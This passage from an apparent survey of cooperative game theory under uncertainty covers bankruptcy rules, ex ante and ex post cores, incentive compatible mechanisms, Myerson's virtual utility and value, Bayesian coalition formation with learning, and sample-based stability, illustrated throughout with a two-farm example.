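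One application is bankruptcy, where a firm's estate is too small to pay its creditors in full. A coalition of creditors is worth whatever remains after the other creditors have received their full claims. The 2010 version of the paper applies five well-known rules for dividing the estate when its size and the claims depend on the state. Of these, only constrained equal awards, which pays every creditor the same amount but never more than their claim, gives a contract in the weak sequential core. A later article by Habis and Herings, *Stochastic bankruptcy games*, reports the same result.

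The farms' game is a bankruptcy game with an estate of 8, in which the farm with good weather claims 8 and the other claims 2. Constrained equal awards gives them 6 and 2, which is the symmetric contract in the weak sequential core. Proportional division gives 6.4 and 1.6. The other three rules, including the one that gives each creditor an equal loss, all give 7 and 1. Neither farm would leave any of these contracts after the weather is known. But in winter, both farms prefer 6 and 2 to the others, and they can credibly switch to it.

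### Which stage should count

Grabisch and Lorenzini would base the ex post core only on the state that occurred, and their survey notes that a contract can then be stable ex post without being stable ex ante. Suppose a contract gives farm 1 a payoff of 7 in a wet year and 5 in a dry one. It passes their ex post test in a wet year, but farm 2 would not have signed it, because farm 2 averages only 2 under the contract and 3 alone.

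Their narrower definition fits the usual meaning of "ex post", but it can only be applied after the harvest. Two farms deciding in winter whether a contract will hold need to check both kinds of year. They can do so by requiring that no coalition blocks in any state, which is also the first condition of the weak sequential core. The narrower definition suits a dispute over this year's money, when payments for other kinds of year no longer matter.

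Kóczy (2019), in *The risk-based core for cooperative games with uncertainty*, treats a departing coalition as an investor who gives up a known payoff for a risky one. Coalitions value the risky payoff by a weighted average over its quantiles, and cautious coalitions give more weight to the bad outcomes. In Kóczy's example, three people are certain to earn 3 by assembling a wardrobe together. A pair earns 3 with probability 0.9, 1 with probability 0.05 and nothing with probability 0.05, and one person alone earns nothing. A pair's expected payoff is 2.75, so the core would be empty if everyone were risk-neutral. If they instead value a payoff by its average over the worst quarter of cases, a pair is worth 2 and an equal split is stable.

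Caution makes leaving less attractive here because a pair must leave before it knows how difficult the job will be. Caution would also protect the farms' even split if a farm had to leave in winter, when it values farming alone as much as a certain 1.5. A farm that can wait until harvest takes no risk, since it leaves only in years when it would earn 6. Requiring farms to give notice in winter would therefore preserve the even split, but someone would have to enforce the rule.

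The appropriate core thus depends on what the players can do. The ex ante core suits farms with an enforceable contract. One of them will regret the even split every year, but that seems a poor reason to reject it, since such regret comes with being insured. Farms without enforcement need the weak sequential core. For a player like the carpenter, Harsanyi's argument rules out basing agreements on the ex ante stage.

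### News that arrives before the signing

Even an enforceable contract cannot insure players against something they already know. Suppose a perfect forecast is published before the farms meet. The farm with the good weather, which is farm 1 in a wet year and farm 2 in a dry year, will not sign for less than 6. The farms can still bind themselves, but they end up in the ex post core, where the most equal split is 6 and 2. Economists call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer. If the farms would divide the gain from cooperation equally after the forecast, the farm with the good weather would get 7 and the other 1, so each farm would pay up to 0.68 in advance to stop the publication.

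The loss arises because the farms read the forecast before they sign. If they sign the even split first, the forecast does no harm as long as the contract binds. It may even help them, for example by letting them choose seed that suits the weather.

A forecast that is sometimes wrong leaves part of the insurance intact. Suppose each kind of year is still equally likely and a public forecast is correct with probability q. After a favourable forecast, the favoured farm expects a utility of q√6 on its own, equivalent to a certain payoff of 6q². It will still accept the even split if 6q² is at most 4, meaning the forecast is correct no more than about 82% of the time. The table assumes that the farms sign after the forecast, that their contract binds, and that the favoured farm receives 4 or its minimum of 6q², whichever is larger.

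| Probability that the forecast is correct | What the favoured farm could get alone, as a sure payment | What the favoured farm receives | Value of the contract before the forecast, as a sure payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 3.84 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 4.86 | 4.86 | 3.95 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3.73 |

If only farm 1 sees a perfect forecast, some full insurance can survive. For risk-averse farms, a contract that always pays 6 to farm 1 and 2 to farm 2 is in the ex ante core. In spring, farm 1 has no reason to leave, whatever the forecast, and farm 2 still prefers a sure 2 to an even chance of 6 or nothing. The farms cannot agree on a replacement, because farm 1 would accept one only in the years when it gains, and in those years farm 2 would lose. With this private forecast, the contract breaks only if farm 2 can still leave at harvest in a dry year. A public forecast would break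 it in spring, because farm 2 would then know when its harvest will be 6.

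## Agreements that depend on truthful reports

In all the contracts so far, both farms knew the weather by the time they divided the harvest. Suppose instead that farm 2's owner lives abroad, so only farm 1 sees the weather. The pooled harvest is 8 in both kinds of year, so farm 2 cannot work out the weather from the accounts, and payments can depend only on what farm 1 reports.

The contract that pays 7 to the farm with the good weather then fails. In a dry year, farm 1 gets 1 if it tells the truth and 7 if it claims that the year was wet, so it always reports a wet year. Farm 2 gets 1 every year, although it would average 3 alone. More generally, if a contract pays farm 1 a for reporting a wet year and b for reporting a dry one, farm 1 reports whichever pays more. To remove the reason to lie, the contract must set a = b, so farm 1's pay cannot depend on its report.

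This does little harm if the farms sign in winter. For risk-neutral farms, the ex ante core shrinks from the endless strip to fixed payments of 3 to 5 for farm 1, which include the even split. In spring, once farm 1 has its forecast, no fixed payment works, because farm 1 wants at least 6 in a wet year and a fixed payment of 6 leaves farm 2 with 2.

### Mechanisms and incentive compatibility

A mechanism is a rule that turns the players' reported types into a joint decision and payments, sometimes using a lottery. It is incentive compatible if no type of any player gains on average by reporting another type while the others tell the truth. By the revelation principle, theorists need to study only incentive compatible mechanisms. If some types bluff in the equilibrium of another procedure, a mediator could ask all players for their true types and then bluff for them exactly as they would have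 done. The outcome would be the same, and nobody would gain by lying to the mediator.

A lottery lets the two farms reach an agreement in spring. If farm 1 reports a dry year, the farms pool their land and farm 1 gets 3. If it reports a wet year, they toss a coin. On heads they pool and farm 1 gets 6, and on tails they farm separately. In a wet year, an honest farm 1 gets 6 either way. In a dry year, a false report would bring it 6 or 0, an average of 3, which is what it gets by reporting honestly. Farm 2 gets 5 in a dry year and an average of 1 in a wet one, so it averages 3, as it would alone. Together, the farms lose 2 in any year they farm separately, or 0.5 a year on average. No incentive compatible mechanism that both would accept in spring loses less.

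Forges and colleagues define a coalition's worth as the largest total expected utility its members can reach with an incentive compatible mechanism. This is never higher than the worth without incentive constraints, and it depends on which mechanisms the coalition may use. In one of their examples, two players share one unit of a good, which is worth 2 to a high type and 1 to a low type. Both players are high with probability 1/7. Otherwise one is high and the other low, with each equally likely to be the high type. Suppose the good goes to the player who claims to be high if only one does, and is destroyed if both do. A low type gains nothing by lying, because the other player is certainly high, so the good would be destroyed. The players' expected total is 12/7. If they could not destroy the good, they would have to give low types a share of it to keep them honest, and the total would be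 at most 11/7.

### When a truthful contract is stable ex ante

Forges and colleagues study the ex ante core in economies where players own goods and can pay each other any amount of money. Without incentive constraints, this core is never empty. The constraints can only lower the worth of smaller coalitions, so the core stays nonempty if the grand coalition can still achieve the same worth as without them.

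A mechanism can make truthful reporting worthwhile if players' possessions reveal their types. It can require players to deposit the goods they claim to own, so nobody can pretend to be richer than they are. A large enough bonus for richer types removes the temptation to pretend to be poorer. The other players pay for each player's bonus in equal shares, which do not depend on their own reports.

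Bets can also keep players honest if their types are correlated. Suppose a third farm with no stake in the contract has a rain gauge that shows the right kind of year with probability 0.8. The two farms return to the contract that pays 7 or 1 and add a bet. Farm 1 receives 2 from farm 2 if its report matches the gauge and pays 8 to farm 2 otherwise. An honest farm 1 expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0 from the bet. If it lies, it expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 8 = −6, which cancels the 6 it would gain by lying in a dry year. Such bets work for almost every common prior if there are at least three players and none is fully informed.

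The core is also nonempty if each player's utility depends only on their own type and either the types are independent or no player has more than two possible types. Rajiv Vohra had earlier found nonempty cores in economies with two traders and in economies with linear utility. Most of these results require large payments. For example, Farm 1 might owe 8 in a year when its contract pays it 1.

Forges and colleagues also construct an economy with an empty core. Player 1 owns one unit of good A, player 2 owns two units of B and player 3 owns two units of C. Only player 1 has private information. Player 1's type is either s or t, with equal probability, and it affects everybody's tastes.

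| | Player 1's utility | Utility of players 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Type s | 2 for A, 1 for each unit of B or C up to two units in total | 3 for A, 2 for each unit of B matched with a unit of C |
| Type t | 1 for A, 0.6 for the first unit of B and of C | 0 for A, 1 for each unit of B or C |

The value of 0.6 is one choice that satisfies their conditions. The best totals for the two types add up to 8 for each pair of players and 12 for all three. If each pair operates half the time, the pairs earn 12 altogether, so the core is nonempty only if the grand coalition earns the full 12.

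To do so, it must give A to player 2 or 3 when the type is s. Those two players need matched units, so player 1 receives equal amounts of B and C, at most one unit of each. When the type is t, player 1 keeps A and gets nothing else. Suppose player 1 receives one unit each of B and C for reporting s, plus a payment k. Type s then gets 2 + k by reporting truthfully and 2 by lying, so k must be at least 0. Type t gets 1 by reporting truthfully and 1.2 + k by lying, so k must be at most −0.2. No payment satisfies both conditions, and smaller amounts of B and C widen the gap between the two bounds on k.

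The grand coalition therefore earns less than 12. The pairs avoid this problem. For example, player 2 can give player 1 two units of B, which are worth only 0.6 to type t. The core is empty even if the grand coalition can use lotteries and throw goods away, and it remains empty after small changes to the tastes, possessions or probabilities.

### Virtual utility

In spring, the two farms sometimes separate only so that farm 1 will report truthfully. Roger Myerson found a way to describe the losses from such separations as the result of serving a different set of preferences. Salamanca (2018) gives the derivation in *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information*.

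It begins with mechanisms that are incentive efficient, meaning that no other incentive compatible mechanism is better for every type of every player. Each maximizes a weighted sum of the types' expected utilities, where λ_i(t) is the weight on type t of player i. Each incentive constraint has a shadow price α_i(s | t), which measures how much the weighted sum would rise if type t were slightly less tempted to report s. The price can be positive only if the constraint binds, meaning that type t is indifferent between reporting t and reporting s. Under the coin-toss mechanism, only the dry type of farm 1 is indifferent.

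Adding the priced constraints to the weighted sum and collecting the terms for each state gives every player a virtual utility. If types are independent, player i's virtual utility from decision d is

v_i(d, t) = { [λ_i(t_i) + Σ α_i(s | t_i)] u_i(d, t) − Σ α_i(t_i | s) u_i(d, t′) } / p(t_i),

where both sums run over i's other types s, and t′ is the list t with s in place of t_i. The subtracted part is what the same decision would give to types that want to imitate t_i. The objective is now the expected total of the virtual utilities, so an incentive efficient mechanism chooses, in each state, only decisions that maximize this total.

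For the coin toss, the weights are 2/3 for farm 1's wet type, 1/3 for its dry type and 1 for farm 2, and the shadow price is 1/6. The wet type's virtual utility is then 4/3 of its own payoff minus 1/3 of what the dry type would get from the same decision. Money is worth the same to both types, so its virtual value equals its real value. Farming alone is worth 6 to the wet type and would be worth 0 to the dry type, so the wet type's virtual utility from it is 8. In a wet year, pooling and separating both give a virtual total of 8, so the farms can toss a coin to choose between them. In a dry year, pooling gives 8 and separating gives 6.

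Myerson's virtual utility hypothesis is that players in this position act as if they were maximizing virtual utility. The hypothesis describes the mechanism better than it describes what the farms want. After tails, both farms know that the year is wet, and they could share 2 more by pooling. But if they did, farm 1 would gain by claiming a wet year when it is dry, so the mechanism works only if they can commit to separating. Myerson's example is a firm that can afford only low wages and has to endure a strike to prove it.

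### Myerson's value

Myerson's 1984 value applies the Shapley value to virtual utilities. Each coalition first chooses a threat, which it would carry out if the others refused to cooperate. If coalitions do not affect outsiders, the threat maximizes the members' total virtual utility. These totals define an ordinary game for each state, and each type's claim is its expected Shapley value, converted back into real utility. A mechanism is a solution if it is incentive compatible and gives each type its claim for some choice of weights and shadow prices.

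For the farms in spring, the weights and shadow price from the coin toss also work here.

| | Farm 1 alone | Farm 2 alone | Together | Shapley value of farm 1 | Shapley value of farm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet year | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Dry year | 0 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 7 |

The dry type's claim is 1, since its virtual and real utilities are equal. The wet type's claim y satisfies (4/3)y − (1/3) × 1 = 8, so y = 6.25. Farm 2's claim is 3.5, the average of 0 and 7.

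A mechanism can pay exactly these amounts. If farm 1 reports a dry year, the farms pool and farm 1 gets 1. If it reports a wet year, the farms separate with probability 7/8, and otherwise they pool and farm 1 gets the whole 8. If farm 1 falsely reported a wet year in a dry one, it would get 8 with probability 1/8, or 1 on average, so it does not gain by lying. Together the farms average 7.125, which is 0.875 less than if they always pooled.

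Forges and Serrano report that every game in Myerson's model has such a value, and that it gives each type at least what that type could secure without an agreement. They also note that the theory justifies the threats only if coalitions do not affect outsiders and players commit to their threats before they know which coalitions will form. For this reason Myerson does not require the threats to be fair or incentive compatible.

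### A mediator who organizes the blocking

The value selects an agreement but does not show whether a coalition would leave it. *Virtual utility and the core for games with incomplete information* (Myerson, 2007) defines an interim core in which a mediator organizes a coalition to block an agreement and may choose that coalition at random.

In the procedure Forges and Serrano describe, players privately report their types to the mediator, who then invites a coalition according to a known plan. The new agreement takes effect for the coalition if everyone invited accepts, and otherwise the old agreement stands. The plan blocks the old agreement if, in some equilibrium, players accept the new one with positive probability. The probability of an invitation can help to distinguish types, as the probability of separating does for the farms.

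The core depends on what the mediator is allowed to do. If the plan always invites the same coalition, the result is Dutta and Vohra's credible core. Myerson allows random plans, but the probability of inviting a coalition can depend only on its own members' reports. If that probability can also depend on other players' reports, an invitation gives the members information about outsiders. This leads to a core defined by Serrano and Vohra, which cannot be larger than Myerson's because the mediator has more ways to block.

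Myerson proves that the core is nonempty for games with a balanced structure, independent types and side payments. The agreement may need to offer severance payments to discourage blocking, and the payments have to balance only on average, not in every state. In large markets with linear utility for money, Serrano and Vohra's version of the core shrinks to the outcomes of a competitive market in which everyone knows the state, but Myerson's does not. Kamishiro, Vohra and Serrano (2022) replace the mediator with players whose proposals can reveal what they know.

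### Objections from three-player games

*Values for Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, 2002) tests Myerson's value with a three-player example. A seller owns a good that is worth nothing to the seller but is worth 90 to a buyer with probability 0.8 and 30 otherwise. Only the buyer knows which. If the two deal alone, the seller's best offer is a price of 90, which earns 72 on average. A broker adds no value to the good but can help the seller collect its full worth to the buyer in both cases, or 78 on average.

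Myerson's value gives the buyer 45 or 15, the seller 39 and the broker nothing. With the broker's help, the need for honest reports does not limit what the grand coalition can achieve, so its shadow prices are zero. The value applies the same prices to the buyer and seller on their own, as if they could also divide the 78 freely. Without the broker, however, they earn the full 78 only if the good is always sold. That requires a price of 30 or less, so the seller can get at most 30 of the 78.

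In de Clippel's alternative, the players arrive in random order and each new arrival makes an offer to those already there. The broker earns money in only one of the six orders, when the buyer arrives first, the seller second and the broker last. The broker then keeps 6, the difference between 78 and 72. On average the broker gets 1, the seller 38, and the buyer the same as before. De Clippel presents the example to encourage research, not to criticize Myerson.

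Salamanca gives an example in which the informed player gets too much. A project costs 10, and any two of three players can carry it out and share its benefits. It is worth 10 to players 1 and 2. To player 3 it is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise, and only player 3 knows which. Players 1 and 2 can earn 5 each together without any risk, while a fair deal with player 3 would give either of them 4.75. Player 3 should therefore be in a weak position, but Myerson's value gives 3.33 each to players 1 and 2, and gives player 3 the same amount if the project is worth 10 to player 3 and 1.67 if it is worth 5.

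The weights in this game double the low type's utility, so a pair with the low type can turn its surplus of 5 into 10 units of virtual utility, as much as any other pair, but only by giving player 3 the whole surplus. The other member has little reason to agree to that threat. Salamanca's value therefore requires every coalition to make a fair threat, one that gives its members equal gains in virtual utility. A pair with the low type is then worth 6.67 instead of 10. Players 1 and 2 get 3.39 each, player 3's high type gets 3.33 and the low type gets 1.11. If threats must also be incentive compatible, the low type gets 0.83.

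For the broker's game, this stricter version gives the broker 0.8, the seller 38.6, and the buyer 45 or 13. Salamanca concedes that the buyer then helps to pay for a service that only the seller needs. Some games also have no value that meets the stricter fairness condition, and Salamanca gives a four-player example in which nobody has private information.

The choice between the two values matters mainly when players cannot pay each other freely. Salamanca (2018), in *On the Values of Bayesian Cooperative Games with Sidepayments*, proves that the two values give every type the same payoff if players can make unlimited payments and coalitions do not affect outsiders, because any coalition can then use payments to make its threat fair. The values also agree in two-player games, such as the farm example.

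### When types can be checked

If everyone can check the types when they carry out the agreement, it needs no incentive constraints. For the farms, virtual utility then equals real utility, and Myerson's value gives farm 1 a payoff of 7 in a wet year and 1 in a dry one, while farm 2 averages 4. When farm 2 cannot check the weather, it loses 0.5 on average and farm 1 loses 0.75 in a wet year. Farm 1 loses nothing in a dry year, even though the constraints are needed because it is tempted to lie then.

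For two players with verifiable types, Salamanca shows that Myerson's solution has the same average payoffs as the cooperative-competitive or "coco" value of Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai. The coco value gives each player half the largest possible total, plus or minus half the advantage one has over the other when they compete. The farms share 8, and their advantages cancel over the two kinds of year, so each averages 4.

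Even if types can be verified, players still have to decide what to reveal while bargaining. Forges and Serrano point to work on this question by de Clippel and Enrico Minelli, who assume that types become verifiable only when the players carry out the agreement.

Sometimes players can check only part of another player's type. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Coalitional Games with Stochastic Characteristic Functions and Private Types*, study a project whose tasks must be finished in order before a deadline. Each player privately knows the probability distribution of the time they need, and a coalition's worth is the prize multiplied by its highest probability of finishing in time. The other players can see how long a player took but not the distribution.

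In their example, two tasks must be done within two units of time. Players 1 and 2 can do the first task, and players 3 and 4 the second. Players 1 and 3 each finish in one unit with probability 3/4, and players 2 and 4 each with probability 1/4. The best team is therefore players 1 and 3, who win the prize with probability 9/16. If players are paid the Shapley value of the reported game, player 1 expects 0.245 of the prize by reporting honestly but 0.349 by claiming to always finish in one unit.

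Zhao and colleagues solve this by basing the pay of those who work on the time they actually took. Players without a task could still exaggerate, since nobody sees them work, so the rule pays them as if they were as good as the player who got the task, and they gain nothing more by lying. Total pay can then exceed what the project earns, but Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on the excess. They also consider an equal split of the prize and the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule from auction theory, which pays each worker the amount they add to the rest of the group. In the example, the rules pay the following average shares of the prize.

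| Rule | Players 1 and 3, each | Players 2 and 4, each | Total paid | Is honesty best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the reports | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.563 | No |
| Shapley value with observed times and bonus | 0.245 | 0.109 | 0.708 | Yes |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.375 | 0 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Equal split | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.563 | Yes |

Zhao and colleagues do not examine the core, which is easy to find in this example. Players 1 and 3 can earn 0.563 without the others, so they will leave if their combined payoff is less than that. Of the three truthful rules, only Vickrey–Clarke–Groves pays them enough, and someone outside the group would have to cover its shortfall of 0.188.

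## Forming coalitions while learning the probabilities

Zhao and colleagues based a worker's pay on the time the job actually took. People who work together repeatedly can also use such results to learn how good their partners are and decide whom to work with next. The players start from the common prior and update it as they learn, and they may end up in several small coalitions instead of the grand coalition.

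### Learning from results

In Chalkiadakis and Craig Boutilier's model, nature draws each player's type once, and each player knows only their own. Each coalition C chooses an action α, such as a project to bid for. The action leads to an outcome s with probability Pr(s | α, t_C), where t_C lists the members' types, and the coalition then earns a reward R(s). The players know these probabilities, so they only have to learn each other's types. Since a coalition's reward is uncertain, its members agree on shares instead of fixed sums. Member i states a demand d_i and receives the fraction r_i = d_i / Σ d_j of the reward.

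Suppose a carpenter thinks that a painter is skilled with probability 0.3. Together they could build a shed, which earns 40 for certain, or a house, which earns 100 if it turns out well and nothing otherwise. The house turns out well with probability 0.8 if the painter is skilled and 0.2 if not. Its expected earnings are 80 with a skilled painter and 20 with an unskilled one, or 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38 given the carpenter's beliefs. The carpenter values the partnership at 40, because the shed is the better project. If the carpenter knew the painter's skill before choosing, the two would build a house only if the painter were skilled, and the partnership would be worth 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52 on average.

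After each round, players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The new probability of a list of types is proportional to

Pr(s | α, t_C) × B(t_C),

where B(t_C) is the old probability. If the carpenter and painter build a house and it turns out well, the probability that the painter is skilled rises from 0.3 to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. If it turns out badly, the probability falls to about 0.10. A shed leaves it at 0.3, because sheds earn 40 whatever the painter's skill.

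Players could instead learn each coalition's average earnings directly. The advantage of learning types is that the knowledge carries over, so a carpenter who has found a skilled painter can use that knowledge for a different project or a larger team.

### How coalitions form from proposals

Chalkiadakis studies two ways of negotiating. In the simpler one, players can take as long as they like. At each step nature picks one player, who can propose to join an existing coalition, change the terms of their current one or work alone. The proposer names an action and asks for the largest share they believe the others will accept. The others accept if none of them expects to lose.

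This process can get stuck. Suppose each of three players earns 2 alone, any pair earns 5 and all three earn 8. They start together with payoffs of 4, 2 and 2. Players 2 and 3 could earn more as a pair, but players can only propose to coalitions that already exist, and neither gains by leaving to play alone.

The remedy is for players who believe a better coalition is possible to experiment occasionally, by making a random offer or accepting a bad one. Chalkiadakis proves that this process reaches the strong Bayesian core with probability 1 whenever that core is nonempty. In 30 simulations of the three-player game, the process with experimentation always ended with payoffs of 3, 3 and 2 in some order, while the process without it never left the starting point. In a majority game with an empty core, the players kept changing partners.

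Chalkiadakis also tested a game in which three players had different beliefs and each coalition had three possible actions. The process with experimentation reached the core in all 30 runs, usually within 100 steps. Without experimentation, it reached the core in 19 runs. A process that made only random offers also reached the core in every run but took 270 steps on average.

### Bargaining equilibria and the Bayesian core

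In the second way of negotiating, each round of delay multiplies later payoffs by a discount factor δ, which is at most 1. In each round, nature picks a proposer at random from the players who are still bargaining. The proposer names a coalition, an action and the members' shares. If all the members accept, they leave the game together; otherwise bargaining continues.

Chalkiadakis, Markakis and Boutilier (2007), in *Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, connect the equilibria of this game with the Bayesian core. In their equilibria, each player's strategy is a best reply at every point of the game, given the others' strategies and beliefs that stay fixed during bargaining.

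- Suppose that the strict Bayesian core is nonempty, both for the whole group and for every smaller group of players. Suppose also that for each arrangement in it, every smaller group has a core arrangement with the same coalitions and demands, minus the missing players. If delay costs nothing, every arrangement in the strict core is then the outcome of some equilibrium.
- If an equilibrium without random choices leads to the same arrangement whoever nature picks to propose, that arrangement is in the weak Bayesian core. This holds for any discount factor.

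The proof of the first part constructs the equilibrium, in which each player proposes their own coalition from the core arrangement and accepts any offer at least as good as that arrangement. If a player could expect to gain by proposing something else that everyone invited would accept, nobody invited would expect to lose, so the arrangement would not be in the strict core. The proof requires that delay not reduce the value of payoffs, because players must be willing to reject offers worse than the core arrangement. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a player who expects 4 next round values it at 3.6 now and would accept 3.7.

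The second part is a proof by contradiction. If the arrangement were outside the weak core, some coalition could offer all its members more. If nature picked one of those members to propose first, that player could propose this coalition. The others would accept, because after a refusal the equilibrium would lead back to the old arrangement. The proposer would therefore gain by deviating, which is impossible in an equilibrium. It follows that if an equilibrium of this kind exists, the weak core is nonempty.

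Fixed beliefs are a strong assumption, since offers and refusals usually reveal something about a player's type, as farm 1's offer did in spring. Chalkiadakis argues that a core cannot take such learning into account. Coalitions leave the bargaining at different times with different information, so there is no single set of final beliefs for judging whether the arrangement is stable.

### Learning during bargaining

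If beliefs can change, the best strategy depends on what players believe, and their beliefs depend on the strategies others use. Chalkiadakis writes down the equations for an equilibrium of strategies and beliefs but finds them intractable in practice. The thesis therefore uses an approximation. In each round, players look a few rounds ahead as if beliefs were fixed, choose their best action, and then update their beliefs based on what the others did.

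The experiments compare this method with one adapted from Kraus, Shehory and Taase, in which players settle for 80% of the best payoff they expect. In the first experiment, five players formed coalitions 500 times, with up to ten rounds of bargaining each time and δ = 0.9. The players differed in skill and at first knew nothing about one another's skills. Those using the approximation earned between 88% and 93% of what the best fixed arrangement would have earned. Those who settled for 80% earned 49%, or 67% if they also learned from the results of their projects. They often disagreed about what a coalition was worth, so they took longer to reach agreement.

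In the second experiment, larger teams were less efficient. Players using the approximation earned between 93% and 96% of the benchmark, and those using the compromise method earned between 59% and 73%. False initial beliefs made almost no difference to players who learned from the bargaining. When they also learned from results, they earned 95.3% after starting with a belief of 0.8 in a wrong type for each partner, and 95.6% after starting with the same belief in the right type. Players bargain according to their own type, so their offers and refusals corrected the false beliefs.

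A third experiment had four strong and four weak players. The best team, two of each, was worth 41.5 on average, but most other mixed teams were worth only 1. Heavier discounting led to better teams. For players who started uninformed and learned only from the bargaining, the average worth of their teams, weighted by how often each formed, rose from 3.8 at δ = 0.95 to 8.4 at δ = 0.5. Chalkiadakis suggests that refusals become more informative when time is short, because both types may refuse an offer when they have time to spare, but perhaps only one would under pressure. Discounting still reduced total earnings from 4794 to 1451, and at δ = 0.5 the compromising players earned 2809, almost twice as much.

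### The value of trying a partner

In the carpenter's example, the shed has the higher average payoff, but the carpenter learns nothing from building one. Suppose they build one house as a trial, which is worth 2 less than a shed on average. With probability 0.38 it turns out well, and another house will be worth about 57.9. Otherwise they go back to sheds, which are worth 40. The next project is then worth 0.38 × 57.9 + 0.62 × 40 = 46.8 on average, 6.8 more than a shed.

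Chalkiadakis expresses this reasoning in two equations. The long-term value that player i places on an agreement with coalition C, action α and demands d is

Q_i(C, α, d, B) = Σ Pr(s | C, α, B) × [r_i R(s) + γ V_i(B_s)],

where the sum runs over the outcomes s, γ is a discount factor between rounds of work, and B_s is the belief after seeing s. The value of holding a belief is

V_i(B) = Σ Pr(C, α, d | B) × Q_i(C, α, d, B),

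where the sum runs over the agreements that player i might end up in. A person deciding alone would simply choose the agreement with the highest value. Here the others also have to agree, so the player can only estimate how likely each agreement is. If the carpenter expects to get the painter for the next project with a probability of only 0.2, and otherwise earns the equivalent of a shed, the trial's expected gain on that project is 0.2 × 6.8 = 1.36. That is less than its cost of 2.

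Solving these equations exactly is infeasible, so Chalkiadakis compares five approximations.

- The myopic method considers only the next payoff. The carpenter builds sheds forever.
- The most-likely-type method treats each partner as certainly having their most probable type. The carpenter treats the painter as unskilled and also builds only sheds.
- One-step lookahead uses the equations but stops after one further round.
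- The perfect-information method adds to each agreement's average payoff the gain from learning the partners' exact types. For the house this gain is 0.3 × (80 − 40) = 12, so the house scores 50 and the shed 40. The bonus is too generous for a single trial, because one house does not settle the question.
- The combined method calculates the perfect-information bonus from the lookahead values.

Chalkiadakis tested them with simulated software companies. Interface designers, programmers and systems engineers formed teams and bid for small, medium or large projects. Players knew each other's profession but not their ability, and saw only their own team's results. Each setting had 30 runs of 500 rounds. In half the settings, players initially considered all ability levels equally likely. In the others, they started with a 0.7 probability that each partner's ability was something other than its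 true level.

The table shows average earnings in the last 50 rounds, as a percentage of what fully informed players earned, when players negotiated for 50 steps before each project.

| Method | Five players, even start | Five players, misleading start | Ten players, even start | Ten players, misleading start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 50 | 46 | 77 | 74 |
| Most likely type | 92 | 41 | 70 | 55 |
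| Myopic | 28 | 35 | 62 | 58 |
| One-step lookahead | 29 | 27 | 40 | 43 |
| Combined | 29 | 26 | 42 | 46 |

The perfect-information method was the most reliable. With ten players and a misleading start, it earned 76.6% of what informed players earned over whole runs, with early rounds weighted more heavily. No other method exceeded 51.7%. Most-likely-type players did very well with five players and an even start, where they quickly found good partners and kept them.

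One-step lookahead did poorly even though it is closest to the exact equations. It has to predict which agreements others will accept, which depends on their beliefs. All players start from the same prior but see different results, so nobody can keep track of what the others believe. It was also slow, taking more than 25 hours for a run with ten players, compared with about 12 minutes for the perfect-information method.

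Players often earned high payoffs without learning much about most of their partners. After 500 rounds with ten players and a misleading start, perfect-information players still gave the true type a probability of 0.5 or less in 82 of the 90 pairs of player and partner. If a player already has good partners, testing a doubtful one may lose more payoff than the information would later bring in.

Stability can stop players from learning. Once an arrangement is in the Bayesian core for their current beliefs, nobody wants to try another, even if the beliefs are wrong. When Chalkiadakis started five players in such an arrangement and kept them there, they earned substantially less than players who used the perfect-information method, who never settled in the core when they negotiated fully. Allowing only one proposal per project left more room for accidental discoveries. For five players with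 an even start, the perfect-information method then earned 1611 per round at the end, compared with 1503 under full negotiation. It earned less in earlier rounds, however, and full negotiation often earned about three times as much over the whole run.

### Stability learned from samples

Bayesian players need a list of possible types, a prior over them and the probability of every outcome. *Probably approximately correct stability of allocations in uncertain coalitional games* (Pantazis, Fele and colleagues, 2023) assumes much less about nature. Nature draws each state independently from the same distribution, which the players do not know. Each player has a private sample of past states. All the players together earn a known amount that does not depend on the state, and they divide it into fixed payments.

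A division passes the test if every smaller coalition S receives at least as much as it would have earned in any state that one of its members has sampled:

Σ x_i ≥ max over i in S, max over k, of u_S(ξ_i^(k)).

Here x_i is player i's payment, the sum runs over the members of S, ξ_i^(k) is the k-th state in player i's sample, and u_S gives the worth of S in that state. The divisions that pass form the scenario core.

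Suppose the farms together always earn 8. Alone, farm 1 can earn anything from 0 to 5 and farm 2 anything from 0 to 3, but neither knows these limits or the odds. Each can use weather records to work out what it would have earned alone in past years. If farm 1 would have earned 4.6 in its best year and farm 2 would have earned 2.7 in its best year, the scenario core gives farm 1 between 4.6 and 5.3.

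A future year can still break the agreement if one farm does better alone than in any recorded year. The chance that K records all miss the best 5% of a farm's possible years is 0.95^K, which is below 0.005 when K is 104. With 104 records each, the farms can be 99% confident that each farm's risk is at most 5% and the total risk is at most 10%. This kind of guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", because there is a 99% chance that the records are not misleading, and if they are not, the remaining risk is at most 10%.

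With more players, the samples have to cover many coalitions at once. Pantazis and colleagues count how many of player i's samples actually affected the chosen division. If this number is s, player i's contribution to the risk is

ε_i(s) = 1 − [β_i / ((N + 1) × C(K_i, s))]^(1/(K_i − s)),

where N is the number of players, K_i the number of player i's samples, and C(K_i, s) the number of ways to choose s of them. The total risk is at most the sum of these contributions, with a confidence of at least 1 − Σ β_i. At most N samples in total can affect a single division, so the players can work out the worst case before collecting any data. The table gives the number of samples that makes the risk at most 10% with 99% confidence.

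| Players | Samples per player | Samples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 232 | 464 |
| 5 | 724 | 3,620 |
| 10 | 1,665 | 16,650 |

Because the formula holds for any number of coalitions, it overestimates how many records are needed. It gives 232 from each farm, whereas 104 are enough by the direct argument.

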